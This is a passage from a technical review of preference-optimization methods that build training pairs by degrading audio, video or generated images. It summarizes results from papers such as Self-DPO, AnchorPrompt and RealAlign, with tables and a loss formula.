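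These large gains come from the training objective in *mDPO*, which keeps the answer fixed and compares the intact recording with the distorted one. They show that distorted audio can be useful in training, but not that a model usually answers worse when given distorted audio.

Playing a recording backward is like flipping a picture. It reverses the answer to "Did the bell ring before the dog barked?", but a listener may still recognize both sounds.

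Milder distortion may leave most answers unchanged. *AnchorPrompt* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-Omni on multiple-choice questions with echo added to the recordings (reverberation), and separately with the answer options in a different order:

| Benchmark | Answers changed by reordering (%) | Effect on accuracy (points) | Answers changed by echo (%) | Effect on accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAKURA | 18.0 | +0.2 | 24.1 | −8.5 |
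| MMAU | 18.4 | +1.4 | 17.2 | −5.3 |
| MMAR | 30.5 | −2.3 | 32.3 | −7.4 |

Echo changed only slightly more answers overall than reordering did, and fewer on MMAU, but it lowered accuracy much more. Counting changed answers would therefore have missed most of the difference between a harmful change and a harmless one. With echo, at least two thirds of the pairs would contain the same answer twice.

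Very strong noise creates the opposite problem. *AnchorPrompt* treats a refusal as the right reply at −20 decibels, where the noise has 100 times the power of the recording. After its training, the share of questions about these noisy recordings that three models answered fell to between 3.3% and 13.4%. The models refused fewer than 0.3% of questions about clean recordings. Label-free pairs from the same recordings would instead mark the refusals about noisy versions as rejected.

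As with images, some questions can be answered without the recording. *Robustness assessment of large audio language models in multiple-choice evaluation* (2025) tested text-only models on the questions and options from two audio benchmarks. The text-only models beat Qwen-Audio-Chat, which was also given the recordings. Developers could drop the questions that a model answers correctly without sound, though they would need the correct answers to identify them. *Learning from Audio-Dependency Errors* (2026) reports modest but consistent gains from removing easy questions of this kind and adding a few examples with empty audio.

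Speech recognition seems well suited to the label-free rule, since noise makes words harder to recognize and developers can set its level precisely. But the closest methods rely on correct transcripts. *Enhancing Audiovisual Speech Recognition through Bifocal Preference Optimization* (2024) creates some preference pairs by distorting the sound and video, and others by putting errors into the correct transcript. *From Oracle to Noisy Context* (2026) uses the correct transcript as the preferred output and the model's own as the rejected one. Nobody seems to have tested whether it is enough to prefer a model's transcript of clean speech to its transcript of noisy speech. This would be easy to test by counting word errors on a few hundred transcribed recordings to see how often the rule is right.

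When a video has sound, a model may report sounds that it has only inferred from the picture. *Don't Let the Video Speak* (2026) addresses this by replacing the soundtrack with one from another video. The new soundtrack is clear but doesn't match the scene, much like the altered instructions for text. This method needs existing captions, which a language model splits into what a person could see and hear. *OmniDPO* (2025) degrades both sound and picture, but has Qwen2-Audio summarize the sound. Both methods therefore get part of their training signal from another source.

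### Degrading the output of image generators

An image generator takes text and produces a picture, so developers can degrade the picture directly. Peng, Wu and colleagues (2025) do this in *Self-Supervised Direct Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. Their method, Self-DPO, uses a picture that fits a prompt as the chosen output and makes a worse one as the rejected output.

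This assumption is often safer because developers can see that blurring a finished picture makes it worse, whereas they can only predict that blurring a table will make the model's answer worse. But they need a good picture to start with. Good pictures with captions are plentiful, but for a question about a table, the equivalent is a correct answer.

A diffusion model generates pictures by removing noise, so the loss compares errors in predicting that noise. If $E(v)$ is the average squared error for picture $v$, Self-DPO minimizes

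$$-\log\sigma\Big(C\,\big[\,(E_{\text{ref}}(v_w)-E_\theta(v_w))-(E_{\text{ref}}(v_l)-E_\theta(v_l))\,\big]\Big)$$

with $C = 2500$. If training lowers the error on the chosen picture by 0.0002 and doesn't change the error on the rejected one, the margin is 0.5. Half of the total loss is ordinary supervised training on the chosen pictures.

An earlier version of the paper, *SUDO* (2025), compared three ways of making the rejected picture for Stable Diffusion 1.5. ImageReward is a learned score of how much people would like a picture, and the CLIP score measures how well it fits the prompt:

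| Training | ImageReward | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| None | −14.8 | 32.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 45.0 | 33.8 |
| Self-DPO, blurred copy | 4.3 | 33.2 |
| Self-DPO, copy with two squares swapped | 24.2 | 32.7 |
| Self-DPO, random other picture | 71.0 | 34.8 |

The blurred copy is almost certainly worse than the original, yet it was the least useful as measured by ImageReward, so knowing which output is better is not enough. This is perhaps because the generator rarely makes such blurred pictures, so learning to avoid them helps little. The random picture may be excellent, but it belongs to a different prompt. As in the experiment with judges, a good output for the wrong request worked better than a bad output for the right one.

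Self-DPO still relies on human preferences, because its chosen pictures were the winners of human comparisons in Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of generated pictures. Supervised training on these winners alone produced about 70% of Self-DPO's gain in ImageReward. The contrast between clean and degraded pictures mattered much more on a newer model, Stable Diffusion XL, where supervised training lowered the score from 50.6 to 30.9 while Self-DPO raised it to 104.0. Peng and colleagues say that Self-DPO surpasses DPO with human comparisons, which holds for most of their measures, but on Stable Diffusion XL ordinary DPO had the higher PickScore, another learned measure of human preference.

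*When Preference Labels Fall Short* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes RealAlign, which starts from professional photographs. A program finds the most noticeable part of each photo, and an older image generator repaints it, often leaving visible flaws. RealAlign treats the original as the preferred image and the repainted copy as the rejected one. PickScore, a model trained on human preferences, selects the best 512 photos.

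Before training on the pairs, RealAlign moves the generator closer to real photos in general. The two stages had different effects on Stable Diffusion 1.5. HPSv3 predicts human preference, and DeQA measures image quality:

| Training | HPSv3 | DeQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.98 | 3.70 |
| Pairs only | 6.11 | 3.93 |
| Real photos only | 6.83 | 3.75 |
| Both | 7.33 | 3.96 |

The pairs alone hardly changed predicted preference but accounted for most of the gain in image quality, as one would expect from pairs that differ mainly in local flaws.

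The assumption becomes less safe as generators improve, because a good one might repaint part of a photo without visible flaws or even make it more attractive. Stronger generators still worked in the experiments, with HPSv3 scores of 7.16 and 7.20. The preferred pictures don't have to be real photos either, as the HPSv3 score reached 8.67 when popular AI-generated pictures from the website Civitai replaced the photos. But those pictures were popular because of users' reactions, so people had again helped to choose the better examples.
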